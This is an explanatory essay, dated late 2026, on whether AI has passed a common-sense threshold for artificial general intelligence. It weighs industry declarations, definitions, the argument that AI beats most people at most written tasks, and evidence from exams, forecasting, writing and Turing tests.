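# Has AI already passed a common-sense threshold for artificial general intelligence?

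## What is being claimed and why it is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with broad mental ability at about the human level. For most of the term's history, people saw AGI as a distant goal and argued about when anyone would reach it. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that it already exists, and within days a number of researchers disagreed. The two sides accept many of the same facts about what current systems can do, so much of their disagreement is about what "broad" and "human level" should mean.

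People who say AI has already reached AGI point to what it does better than most people, such as solving mathematical problems. Those who disagree point to things almost anyone can do that AI cannot do, or cannot do dependably, such as learning a job by doing it. Both sides can draw on the same research, such as the framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026 for comparing AI with ordinary people one mental faculty at a time. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still refuse to call GPT-6 AGI, DeepMind judges that leading models exceed most people in mathematics, memory for facts and pattern recognition. They fall behind most people in learning from new experience, keeping hold of a long conversation and reading social situations. This mix of abilities, far above the human level in some tasks and far below it in others, is called a jagged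 profile.

### The systems in question

The dispute centres on large language models. A developer trains such a model on a vast body of text to predict the next word, and then trains it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A model that has acquired both can attempt almost any task that a person can put into words.

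Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. A model becomes an agent when it takes actions as well as giving answers. It opens a web page or runs a program, uses the result to choose its next step, and repeats this until it finishes the task. How well an agent does depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

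The harness can greatly affect a model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the alternative. Anyone who cites a score for Astra therefore has to say which harness produced it.

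### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for reporters, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI. He said "I think it might be about this model" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he also said "I think we're there," but left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified.

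Brockman's case rested largely on computer use, which he thought could count as the start of the era, Fortune (2026) reported. He explained why it matters to him before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. For two years, he said, a model could use a piece of software only if somebody had written a special connector for it, and much software had none. A model that works through the screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle use any software a person can. In the same interview, Brockman granted that people define AGI differently and that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He predicted that Astra, or the model before or after it, would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

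Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote "AGI has arrived" on the social network X on 6 September, congratulating OpenAI. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang had made a similar declaration in March, which Kahn (2026) covered in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Huang cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw at the time, according to TechSpot (2026).

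Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and it put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes these interests and rightly adds that they do not make Huang's claim false. However, his word is weak support for the claim because of them, so it has to be judged on other evidence.

Neither Huang nor Brockman said what evidence would settle the matter. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, a research association, found no particular definition, test or threshold in either statement. Huang offered no definition, but the review is slightly too harsh on Brockman, to whom The Next Web attributes OpenAI's own wording, systems "generally smarter than humans". Still, that phrase could not serve as a test because it doesn't specify which tasks or which humans.

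OpenAI as a company did not adopt the claim. Its launch posts listed benchmark scores but did not use the term AGI. Its leaders also disagreed with one another. Huxiu reports that within about ten days, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system that deserved the name by the end of 2026, chief research officer Mark Chen put the company 80% of the way there, and Brockman announced the AGI era. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to press coverage quoted by Siegler.

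### The first replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, responded to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports his objection that Huang had supplied "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

Two Australian researchers gave fuller reasons in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra matched every human cognitive ability, and confidently predicted that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His prediction is plausible given the jagged profile of Astra's abilities. Such failures would count against AGI if general intelligence means having every ability that people have, but much less if it means being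 ahead of most people on most things.

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a more basic objection. She argued that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has entered a different category of intelligence. She did not accept that Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her premise seems sound, but it better supports the conclusion that nobody can yet say whether Astra is AGI than the conclusion that it is not. Huxiu's essay similarly overreaches by treating the disagreement itself as proof that AGI has not arrived. People who define AGI differently will keep disagreeing about it however capable the systems become.

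ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark that featured most in the publicity, was also careful. It said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet. A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported complaints from outside evaluators that Astra's record scores came more from heavy prompt optimisation than from general intelligence. The difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much a favourable set-up can add. But the set-up cannot explain the whole advance, because Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's own harness on a benchmark where, by Forrester's account, leading models had been scoring about 1%.

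Others joined Brockman and Huang in saying yes. Forrester, a consultancy, judged that Astra now narrowly met the criteria the firm had published in August 2025. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Others chose a halfway term, such as "proto-AGI" in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a newsletter essay on education (Bauschard, 2026).

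### What a threshold consists of

A threshold is the line a system must cross to count as AGI. A usable threshold needs a set of tasks, a human comparison, a required score and a rule for combining the results. Johnson identified what the phrase "generally smarter than humans" leaves out by asking which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions, and with what tools and memory.

The choice of reference human, the person or group an AI is compared with, can reverse a verdict. It might be a random adult, a well-educated adult, a skilled worker or the best expert in the world. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI a field of study, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own. He was comparing Astra with himself, but many adults could not do unaided what he can, so a system that only equalled him would be far ahead of them. ARC Prize instead compares Astra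 with the median of the people it tested, and found that Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. A task is paper-solvable if a person can state it fully and answer it in writing, without acting in the world or working on it for weeks. Answering an exam question or finding the weak clause in a contract is paper-solvable, but repairing a tap or running a shop for a season is not. Current AI looks strongest on paper-solvable tasks, so a threshold that counts only those is easier to cross.

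When a system has a jagged profile, strong on some tests and weak on others, the verdict can depend on the aggregation rule, which is the rule for combining its scores. Suppose that a system takes ten tests on which the reference human scores 100, and that it scores 150 on eight of them and 40 on the other two. It passes if it only has to beat the human on a majority of tests, and it also passes on its average score, which is 128. But it fails if its weakest score must reach the human level, and further gains on the eight strong tests would not change that.

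Without relying on a theory, many people would say AI has reached general intelligence once it is better than most people at most mental tasks. This common-sense threshold compares AI with an ordinary adult and requires it to do better on a majority of tasks, but it doesn't specify which tasks to include.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest models now do expert work in many fields, though unevenly. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society relays OpenAI's account that an unreleased model stronger than Astra generated the proposed proof, and that OpenAI then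 used Astra to formalise and verify it. Astra can also use ordinary software to lay out circuit boards and fill in draft tax returns. It scores lower on tests of agents, where the AGI Society lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Its reliability is also limited. According to Huxiu's essay, Astra can do 12 hours of work on its own at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%. Forrester notes that what the model learned during the ARC-AGI-3 games disappeared when the run ended. Newer models have since improved on some of these results. In ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

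### What is not at issue

People often confuse AGI with superintelligence, which is ability far beyond the human level. Agüera y Arcas treats a system's level of intelligence and its generality as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The early AGI researchers expected machines to pass the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", but they had a separate name for what would come next. Forrester complains that some sceptics, including Marcus, now ask for achievements that would require superintelligence.

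Consciousness is the capacity to have subjective experiences. Even if a system could do every mental task that a person can, it might still be unclear whether it feels anything. An AI can pass a common-sense threshold for AGI without being superintelligent or conscious.

### Four answers

Four views of what the threshold should demand lie behind most of the argument:

- AI qualifies if it does better than most people at most tasks that they could solve on paper, and on this view it has already qualified.
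- AI qualifies only if it can learn something unfamiliar from limited experience, which is the ability that François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, puts at the centre of intelligence.
- AI qualifies only if it lacks none of the mental faculties that people have and is reasonably consistent across them, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds.
- AI qualifies only if it can do the jobs that people do for pay, a standard close to the one in OpenAI's charter.

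## The argument that AI now beats most people at most written tasks

People who think AI already qualifies as AGI usually rely on some form of the majority argument. No single author has set out the whole argument, so this version combines claims from several:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. A fair threshold for general intelligence must not exclude most people.
3. Much mental work fits on paper.
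4. AI beats most people at most of this work.
5. Therefore, AI has crossed the threshold.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig come closest to stating this argument in full. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), they wrote that leading language models performed competently at almost any information task that people can do, as long as someone can pose and answer it in ordinary language and measure the result. However, performing competently is a lower bar than outperforming most people, and they preferred rating models on many dimensions to giving a yes-or-no verdict. Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, made the stronger claim just after the company released its o1 model in December 2024. Kazemi wrote that AI was not yet better than any human at any task, but that it was "better than most humans at most tasks". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already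 Achieved AGI"*, calls this a convenient and unconventional definition of AGI, since it does not require AI to match experts in the task.

### Why the bar should not exclude most people

The first premise sounds obvious, but Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are truly general. They have a point, because no person can do every mental task and most people can do only a small share of the tasks that somebody can do. But an intelligence can be general without being able to do everything, as Sloan notes in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026), crediting the point to Chollet. Doubting the premise also does little to support the view that AI has not reached AGI, because if humans lack general intelligence, it makes no sense to ask whether AI has reached the human level of it.

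The best defence of the second premise is *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a 2025 essay on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong. Many definitions of AGI ask for a system that can do anything a human can do on a computer. The author points out that this includes everything Einstein could do. A system would need the talents of many different geniuses to qualify, and perhaps no human would. The author concludes that any definition "should include at least the average human".

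The essay then distinguishes three grades of AGI. Baby AGI can solve novel problems at a level well inside the human range, even if below average. Weak AGI reasons as well as an average person but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to learn as it goes. Strong AGI can do everything the average person can do on a computer. In 2025 the author thought baby AGI clearly existed and weak AGI was almost here. The majority argument requires something close to weak AGI, because a system could beat most people at most written tasks without perception or lasting memory. Someone who thinks only strong AGI counts as AGI can therefore accept the second premise and still reject the conclusion.

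One reader reversed the essay's title, saying that a definition of AGI that includes most humans is the bad one. The reader argued that most people cannot do the things that make humanity's achievements interesting, and that writers had spent years using "AGI" for something far more dangerous than current AI. The author replied that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence, such as those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This reasonably answers the point about danger, but it doesn't show that most people who used the term were comparing AI with the average person.

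Another reader noted that most people do not know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play a decent game, and suggested comparing AI with the median person after a month of training. The essay's author accepted something similar for strong AGI, provided the AI also gets whatever training the human gets. The chess example is a serious problem for the majority argument because so many other tasks are specialised too. Most adults would score close to zero at translating Latin, so an AI could beat them and still translate badly. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, adds that beating randomly selected people is not very interesting, since employers don't fill most jobs at random.

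### What the fourth premise says exactly

"Most people at most tasks" is vague until someone says how to count the tasks. Suppose we list the paper-solvable tasks and give each one a weight for how much it matters, so that the weights add up to one. Now draw a task at random, with heavier tasks proportionally more likely to come up, and let *q* be the share of adults that the AI beats at it. The fourth premise is that tasks with *q* above one half carry more than half of the weight:

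P(*q* > ½) > ½

The table gives an invented example with five families of tasks. The values of *q* stay the same in both columns and only the weights change.

| Task family | *q* | Equal weights | Weights by everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Drafting and summarising | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Working out what a message really meant | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
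| Keeping track of a long correspondence | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| **Total weight where *q* is above ½** | | **0.60** | **0.35** |

The AI beats most people at 60% of the tasks when all tasks count equally, which makes the premise true, but weighting the tasks by how often people do each kind lowers the figure for the same AI to 35%, which makes the premise false.

Even if we weight every family of tasks equally, the result depends on how we divide up the tasks. If we split mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, there are seven families and the AI leads at five of them, or 71%. If we leave mathematics whole and split the long correspondence into three kinds, the AI leads at three out of seven, or 43%. Anyone who asserts the fourth premise has to defend both the test results and a way of dividing and weighting the tasks.

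The premise is also easy to confuse with similar claims, such as that a random adult would lose to the AI at a random task more often than not. In the example, that claim is true with both sets of weights, since the average value of *q* is 0.71 with equal weights and 0.56 with everyday weights, but the premise is true with only one of them.

Counting by task can also give a different result from counting by person. Imagine three equally large groups of people, A, B and C, and three tasks of equal weight. The AI beats groups A and B at the first task, groups A and C at the second, and nobody at the third. It therefore beats two thirds of people at two thirds of the tasks, which satisfies the premise. But everyone in groups B and C, two thirds of the population, beats the AI at two of the three tasks.

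Finally, *q* depends on the conditions of the test, so a value of *q* means little unless we know what tools and how much time the people had. A reader of Todd's essay observed that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software. Similarly, the share of adults that an AI beats at arithmetic will fall sharply if the adults may use calculators.

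### How a typical person fares

We can apply the same test to people. Leaving ties aside, half of adults score above the median at any task. Each person's total is the combined weight of the tasks at which they are above the median. The average total is exactly one half, because half of adults get each task's weight and the weights add up to one. This holds for any tasks and weights, even if the same people tend to be good at everything. On average, then, adults are exactly at the threshold that the majority argument sets.

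Individuals are spread out on both sides of the line. If skill at one task had nothing to do with skill at another, nearly everyone would be close to the line on a long list of evenly weighted tasks. In fact, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so some clear the line easily and others fall far short. If the spread is about even, half of adults pass. This supports the majority argument, since an AI that passes has done something about half of humanity could not. The line could hardly be higher without undermining the second premise.

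Some stricter standards would exclude nearly everyone. Nobody could match the best human at every task, and even requiring the median level at every task would exclude most people. A reader commenting on *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong essay from February 2026, proposed roughly the median standard, suggesting that an AGI must beat 50% of human participants at every task anyone can define. If ten tasks call for unrelated skills, only one person in 1,024 will be above the median at all of them. Even if scores follow a bell curve and every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 will be above the median at all ten tasks, and only one in 101 at a hundred tasks.

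A fair threshold can also require what almost everyone can do. Suppose a system must reach, on each of fifty tasks, the level that 99% of adults reach. If people's failures at different tasks were unrelated, about 61% of adults would pass (0.99 to the power of 50), and more would pass if the failures were concentrated in the same people. So most people would meet this threshold, but an AI with one serious gap would fail however well it did on the other 49 tasks. The second premise rules out thresholds that are too high but doesn't determine which of the rest is right, so the majority argument must also assume that a majority count is the right way to combine results across tasks.

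In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus rejects the last step for a broader reason. He argues that even impressive success at individual tasks, many of them well known, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. If he is right, the argument fails however the tasks are weighted or the results combined.

### Earlier claims that AI had arrived

People were making versions of this argument well before AI was good enough to support it. Around the start of 2023, *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* declared that AI had passed the intelligence of the average human. It cited a score at the 52nd percentile on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and a slightly below-average result on an IQ test. It also cited systems that could write programs, draw, compose music or play the board games Stratego and Diplomacy. The author drew a rule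 of thumb from these cases, that a large AI lab can reach average human performance at any task if it invests enough, but admitted that nobody could falsify it.

The main weakness of this case was that it combined results from many different systems. A program that plays Diplomacy well has a high *q* for Diplomacy and no score for the SAT, but the majority argument needs a single system that does well across the list. One reader made a similar point by distinguishing AI methods that can solve general problems from methods that can do so only after months or years of work by the world's leading engineers. Another reader asked ChatGPT to explain how to add 237 and 465 and got errors every time. The declaration was premature, but these objections are also weaker now that one model, GPT-6 Astra, can solve very hard mathematics problems, write software and operate programs through the screen.

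*AGI is Here* starts from what AGI would have meant to someone in 2018: an AI that could think, plan, achieve goals, and "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". The author thinks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both released that February, clearly meet the first three criteria. The fourth is debatable because neither model can make a peanut butter sandwich, but the author attributes this to the harness and expects a few weeks of work and some advances in robotics to fix it. The essay calls the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough for the label to be reasonable.

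This claim is weaker than the fourth premise, because a system can attempt most tasks and still do them worse than most people. It also rests largely on the author's experience of writing code with the models. One reader complained that the essay gave no examples of the models meeting the first three criteria, and another said that the models were much less competent outside coding. The author replied that the essay was not meant as a rigorous argument. On the harness, Todd answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill and that, in any case, if nobody has built the right software yet, we don't yet have AGI. That seems right, since people always use and test a model together with a harness.

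Sloan relies on a plain reading of the word "general". Earlier AI systems each served one purpose, while language models turned out to do a great many things, which Sloan takes to be enough without any comparison with people. Sloan dates the arrival of AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 could do better on a wide range of language tasks than models trained for those tasks. This reading captures what was new about language models, but it leaves out the human level, so GPT-3 would count as AGI even if most people could beat it at most written tasks.

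### Leaving out what does not fit on paper

The third premise is plausible as it stands. It is harder to decide whether a test of general intelligence can justifiably leave out mental work that cannot be done in writing.

The usual reply to the objection that AI lacks a body is the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech but was no less intelligent for his disability. The example comes from a 2026 essay in *Nature* by four researchers at the University of California San Diego, which readers debated in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The researchers add that people would call an alien intelligent even if it could communicate only by radio. They conclude that the ability to move is separate from general intelligence, and that demanding a body of AI shows a bias in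 favour of humans.

Two readers thought this argument was too hasty. Will Conner replied that people who connect intelligence with having a body mostly don't require a human body. They think general intelligence requires taking in feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, which Hawking did all his life. Daniel Story pointed out that the *Nature* paper itself defines AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, then the alien is intelligent but lacks AGI by the paper's own definition, and it is odd to call the requirement of a body biased.

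Hawking's case shows that a person can have general intelligence while answering only in words. This justifies restricting the form of the answers, but a paper test also restricts the tasks. It leaves out work that takes weeks and tasks that require following events as they happen. Hawking could do both, since he pursued research problems for years and took part in conversations with the people around him.

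In another comment in the Daily Nous discussion, David Duffy extended the defence to memory. He compared language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs memory, and argued that such deficits do not mean a person lacks general intelligence. This is a better reply than the Hawking example because long projects depend on memory. But it addresses deficits one at a time, and the more gaps a system has at once, the less it resembles any of the people in the comparison.

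People may also have restricted the test to written tasks because that suits the machines. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer, and counting only written tasks narrows the definition further.

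The pattern of AI's weaknesses gives this suspicion some support. In early 2026, Todd listed things that AI did worse than almost all humans, including finding its way around websites, running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it, learning from more than about a week's experience, and managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. A paper test would leave out nearly all of these. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a framework by Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others, scores AI on ten abilities against the standard of a well-educated adult. By Todd's summary, GPT-5 was close to the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, which are the easiest to test on paper, but far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing.

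Still, the match is imperfect. Todd's list also includes judging how confident to be in a statement, which a written test can measure. And a written test leaves out operating software, where Astra has since made progress.

The restriction has a cost for the argument too, because a majority of the written tasks may be a minority of all mental tasks. Let *p* be the share of mental work that fits on paper, *a* the share of that work at which AI beats most people, and *b* the same share for everything else. AI beats most people at most mental tasks only if

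*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > ½

If 60% of mental work fits on paper and AI leads at 70% of that work, it leads at 42% of all mental work. To lead at more than half, it would also have to lead at more than a fifth of the work that does not fit on paper. If AI led at 90% of the work that fits on paper and none of the rest, more than 56% of mental work would have to fit on paper for AI to lead at most of it. The third premise is only that "much" mental work fits on paper, and neither Kazemi nor Agüera y Arcas and Norvig estimate how much. Without an estimate, even a large lead at written tasks cannot establish that AI has passed the common-sense threshold, which covers mental tasks of every kind.

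## How AI and ordinary people compare on written tasks

Whether AI beats most people at most written tasks is partly a question of fact, and answering it requires an estimate of *q*, the share of adults that an AI beats, for each kind of task. Few studies provide one. Researchers usually compare models with each other or with experts, and many of the comparisons with ordinary people used models that are now out of date. The evidence is best for forecasting and for passing as human in a short conversation, and more indirect for exams, writing and advice.

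### Exams

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published the share of human test takers that the model beat on various exams, including 90% on the bar exam for American lawyers. A later analysis found problems with this comparison. According to One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, the corrected figures put GPT-4 ahead of 69% of everyone who took the exam, but only 48% of those who passed. The model's lead over adults in general must have been far greater, since nearly all the test takers had studied law, but a lead over people who never learned the subject means little.

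The MMLU is a multiple-choice quiz on a wide range of academic and professional subjects. Non-specialists score 35% on it, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while experts score about 90% in their own fields. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models scored around 90% by late 2024. A single model could therefore match experts across the whole quiz, which no person could do.

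Newer exams are harder, and their makers designed them to challenge AI, not to compare it with the public. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, and its makers discarded any question that a leading model could already answer. One question requires translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, report that the best score rose from 8% in early 2025 to 38.3% a year later. Most adults could answer hardly any of these questions, so even the early models were probably ahead of them.

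School tests would make a fairer comparison, since most adults have at least seen the material. Romero and colleagues used questions from several, including PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds, to help put people and AI on the same scales. They found that current models compare better with people in knowledge than in other abilities, so exams that mainly test knowledge will tend to overstate AI's overall ability relative to people's.

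### Forecasting

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison, because nobody knows the answers when the test takes place and a model cannot have learned them in training. The best-known benchmark is *ForecastBench* (2024), on which people and AI systems estimate the probability of future events, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month's time. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the penalty for each answer is

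(*p* − *o*)²

The average penalty is the Brier score, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The benchmark's makers put 200 randomly chosen questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. At least 40 members of the public answered each question. Their median answers had a Brier score of 0.145, against 0.111 for the superforecasters, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025). At first, the public's median was ahead of every language model. By October 2025, it had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

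This is better evidence for the majority argument than it may seem. Taking the median of about fifty answers cancels out many individual mistakes, so the median is usually more accurate than most of the people who contributed to it. An AI that beats the median has probably beaten well over half of them. The people in the public group were also educated non-experts, who may well set a higher bar than random adults would.

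One weakness is that GPT-4.5, the leading model at the time, received the current market forecast with each question taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions made up half of the final score, and the model mostly copied the forecasts, with a correlation of 0.994 between its answers and the market's. But the other half came from questions based on public statistics, which had no market forecast to copy, and AI systems caught up with superforecasters on those in May 2026. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

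Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment is a superforecasting firm with an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair, and the institute includes the same caveat. It matters much less for a comparison with the public, whom the superforecasters beat comfortably. Live contests have also been close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. If AI is about level with professionals, it is very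 likely ahead of most adults.

### Writing and advice

Studies of writing mostly compare AI with professionals. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three models from 2024 with writers who had master's degrees in creative writing. Both imitated fifty acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, which readers judged in blind pairs. The 516 general readers, all college-educated, chose the AI excerpt as better written 50–62% of the time, depending on the model. The 28 readers with creative writing degrees strongly preferred the human excerpts. The researchers then gave a model further training on each author's complete works. After that, even the readers with creative writing degrees chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%.

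The New York Times ran a larger but less controlled test in March 2026, a quiz with five pairs of short passages. Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* describes how the quiz presented passages by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin alongside passages by AI. More than 86,000 people took the quiz, and 54% preferred the AI passages, according to a post by the company SmarterX. These readers chose to take part, and with only five pairs, the result depends heavily on which passages the newspaper picked.

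None of these comparisons included writing by ordinary adults. But if readers like AI's short passages about as much as those of trained writers, they would probably like them better than what most adults could write. It is less clear how well readers' preferences reflect quality. The general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues barely agreed about which excerpts were better written. Their agreement was 0.08 for the unmodified models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

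Readers may favor text that is easy to read. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs, and they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Readers in a 2024 poetry study were also confused, identifying AI poems correctly 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* infers that they could tell the two kinds of poem apart to some extent but had the labels reversed. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many professional writers who learned that they had preferred AI text said they could no longer confidently tell it from good human writing.

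Results also depend on the study's set-up. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* compared readers' reactions to stories by people and by ChatGPT. Readers felt more empathy for the human stories when both kinds came from existing collections (an average of 4.01 against 3.83), but more for ChatGPT's when it wrote a new story in response to the reader's own (4.30 against 3.96).

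AI also does well at fitting advice to the person who asked for it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated answers to letters from a newspaper advice column without knowing whether an expert or an AI had written them. They rated the AI higher for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5), and their ratings for scientific quality did not differ significantly. The column's experts are a harder comparison than a friend or neighbour would be. For a comparison with people in general, we have to go back to GPT-4, which was better than 85% of people at helping someone see a difficult emotional situation in a new light, according to One Useful Thing. This estimates *q* directly, but only for one narrow task and an old model.

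### Persuasion and the Turing test

The figures on debating are also from the GPT-4 period. One Useful Thing reports that people were nearly twice as likely to be persuaded by an AI as by an average human opponent. In a more recent contest, AI and ordinary people each tried to convince a stranger that they were human.

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and has to say which is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used an easier version in which each interrogator talks to only one witness. They found that interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time.

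Jones and Bergen ran Turing's version of the test with newer models in 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and 158 paid online participants with an average age of 39. Each person played four rounds as an interrogator and four as a witness. The interrogator saw one conversation on each side of a split screen and had up to five minutes to reach a verdict. A typical game contained only eight messages.

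The researchers tested three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All three models received a basic prompt with some background information and the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 also received instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

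| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators had been guessing, they would have picked each machine as the human about 50% of the time. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not guessing, so GPT-4.5's 73% means they found it more convincing than the real people. The result also held up in a second experiment with longer conversations, in which 205 online participants talked for fifteen minutes and picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time.

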